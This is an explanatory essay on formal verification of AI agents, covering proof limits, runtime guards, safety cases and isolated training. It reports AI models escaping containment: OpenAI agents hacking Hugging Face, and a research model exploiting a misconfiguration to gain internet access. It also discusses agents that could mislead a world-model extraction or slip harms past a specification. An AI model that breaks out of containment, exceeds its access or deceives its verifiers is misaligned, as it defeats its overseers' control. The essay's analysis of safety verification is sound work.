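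$K_\varepsilon$ can be far smaller than a table of the environment. If one rule determined the correct button on every machine, that rule would be an adequate world model, and a general agent could be almost as short because it could consist of the rule and a planner. So without a time limit, the shortest general agent is about as long as the shortest adequate world model, and with a limit it may be much longer. A world model also does not have to capture every aspect of the environment (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). For example, an agent that books train tickets needs to know the timetable but not what the rails are made of.

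A long policy can still be easy to verify if its parts can be checked separately. The 418 MB cruise-control table was safe by construction because the synthesis program had checked its states one by one. A person could check a million facts about buttons the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar point about proofs. Searching for one proof of length $2n$ may mean trying $2^{2n}$ candidates, while searching for two separate proofs of length $n$ takes $2^n+2^n$. With $n=20$, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. So a general agent may have no short replacement but still have a long one that can be checked in parts. A trained network is much harder to check this way because it stores its facts in overlapping sets of weights.

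### What can a proof establish?

Legg also found that in any consistent formal system, there is some $m$ such that for $n$ above $m$, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. If such proofs existed, a program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that certified a predictor for $n$, and print that predictor. The program would need to contain only the formal system and $n$, so its length would grow with $\log n$. But the predictor has no description much shorter than $n$ bits, which is a contradiction once $n$ is large. Legg estimates that $m$ is around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

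This limit applies to proofs of competence. Safety properties can be much easier to prove. The motor programs of Ahmed and colleagues end by clipping each command to the motor's range, so a proof that the command stays in range needs only that last step, however long the program is. Unless one counts the motor limit as trivial, this is a counterexample to a critic's suspicion, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is impossible. The suspicion is more plausible for properties that depend on the whole computation, such as whether an agent will keep pursuing the goal it was given.

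Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, by which every statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is correct in principle, since one could check every state of a fully specified computer. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, and the number of states to check doubles with every bit of memory. A system can be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that an attack exists.

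Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom *On Controllability of AI* also quotes, objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove an agent would stay close to its initial goal, except for agents that need an infeasible amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the first objection that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%.

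They add that if an AI is capable enough to be a serious danger, an accurate enough world model should be possible too. Richens and colleagues support this by showing how to extract one from the agent. But the extracted model can omit rare transitions, which is a serious problem for safety. In the earlier example, with $n=1{,}001$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate for a transition of probability 0.001 can be off by 0.0015, so the model might leave it out. If that transition is an accident, a proof based on the model would not cover it. The method also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives, so an agent that chose its answers to mislead the observer could produce a false model.

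### Learning after the proof

A short program might still become a general agent by learning. It could start with little more than a learning rule, then read manuals, try things out and store what it finds. This is consistent with the lower bound on length, which applies only once the agent performs well. By then the policy's length includes everything in memory as well as the original program.

The difficulty in verifying a general-purpose agent is deciding what to prove. Suppose a delivery robot draws its own map of a building and must never enter the laboratory. A proof that it stays out when using one map no longer applies once the robot updates the map. A proof for every map it might draw is impossible, because one of those maps labels the laboratory as a corridor, and a robot using that map will drive in. A speed limit is easier to guarantee, because if the last line of the program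 caps the speed and learning cannot change that line, the cap holds whatever the robot has learned.

### Checking each action with a guard

A sensor at the laboratory door that stops the motors would also work, without any proof about the map or the program that draws it. The 11-node cruise-control tree lists every safe action in each state, so it could similarly guard any other controller, including a huge network that nobody understands. If the network outputs a command to accelerate when the gap is too small, the guard substitutes a safe action. The proof covers the guard and the physics of the two cars, so the network affects how well the car drives but cannot cause a collision unless the assumed physics is wrong or a sensor fails.

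Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup system in case it is, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They also suggest approving an agent for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof then has to cover a shorter period of behaviour.

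Guards are harder to write when the agent's actions have wide effects. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a guard that judged it reliably would need a detailed world model. The guard could then be as long and as hard to verify as the agent. Short guards suit narrower rules, such as refusing a login without valid credentials or keeping a device within a certain area.

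### What each diagnosis recommends

If a distilled policy is too large because the language can't represent it compactly, one can use another language, such as one with quadratic tests for cruise control. If the teacher is the cause, one can drop it and search directly for a policy with high return, or keep the teacher close to the student, as PROPEL does. If the search is at fault, one can try a different search, which coding agents have made fairly easy. None of these remedies works if the complexity is intrinsic to the task. Engineers should then verify something other than a small copy of the whole policy.

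Since the cause of a failure is rarely known in advance, it makes sense on a narrow task to try another language and a direct search before giving up. But for a general agent, the lower bound on program length applies in every language. If the agent must encode a lot of information about its environment, no short program can replace all of it. Parts of it may still distil well. For example, the part that parks a car could be small even if the part that plans the journey is not.

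| What one verifies | Example | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One component | The code that sets motor speeds | How the rest of the agent uses it |
| Each output | A program translated from C into Rust, with a proof that both versions behave alike | Whether the original program was safe to run |
| A runtime guard | The cruise-control tests | Any harm that the guard's rule does not cover |
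| The agent's surroundings | A computer that cannot connect to the internet | What the agent does through the channels it is allowed to use |

The second row resembles a further suggestion by Tegmark and Omohundro, that we could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. The AI would find the proof, which is the hard part, and a simple program would check it. One such checker, for the proof language Metamath, takes about 300 lines of Python. Although this approach needs no distillation, it requires a specification for each kind of action.

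### A verified controller from an unverified agent

A general agent can also write a narrow controller, which a solver then verifies. Coding agents already write good controllers, but the studies showing this did not include proofs. A proof about the finished code holds regardless of the agent's size or motives. Tegmark and Omohundro would let the AI write both the code and the proof but never the proof checker, so that a dishonest agent could not get a false proof accepted.

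The agent could still deliver a controller that meets the specification but does something unwanted, like the three-node cruise controller that is safe but doesn't take passengers anywhere. Another controller might drive perfectly but also send the passengers' routes to a stranger, if nobody had thought to forbid it. If the agent also writes the specification or the world model, it can choose what to leave out. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

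The proof does not cover the agent's conduct while it works, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Verifying a program that those agents had written would not have prevented the attack. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI that only writes proofs would be safer if it interacted only with a theorem prover and learned only mathematics and computer science. An agent that writes controllers could work under similar restrictions, with access only to a simulator and a single output file, but someone would have to make sure that it could not escape them.

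Narrow controllers also cannot replace an assistant whose users may ask for anything. An agent could write a new controller for each request, but it would still have to interpret the request, choose a specification and decide when to run the controller. The general policy that makes those decisions would remain unverified.

### How developers argue for safety now

Developers of the most capable AI systems are starting to use *safety cases*, but they do not offer proofs that their agents are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a formal proof, but it can also rest on tests, monitoring and expert judgement.

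*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes guidelines for safer reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in September 2026. The guidelines combine alignment training, which aims to make a model act as intended, with containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

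OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its process by November, and that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company therefore trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. On Dalrymple and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, automated attacks of this kind are at about level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

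Attacks like these can reveal a weakness but cannot show that none remain. In October, Singh's Reuters article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had already tightened its security and restarted training by then.

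Of OpenAI's safeguards, isolation looks like the best candidate for a formal proof. "No connection leaves this cluster" is a short specification, and checking it doesn't require understanding the model inside. Programmers have proved properties of a small operating system, the seL4 microkernel, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. The proof would have to cover the machines' actual settings as well as the design. OpenAI stopped training in September because a research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access.
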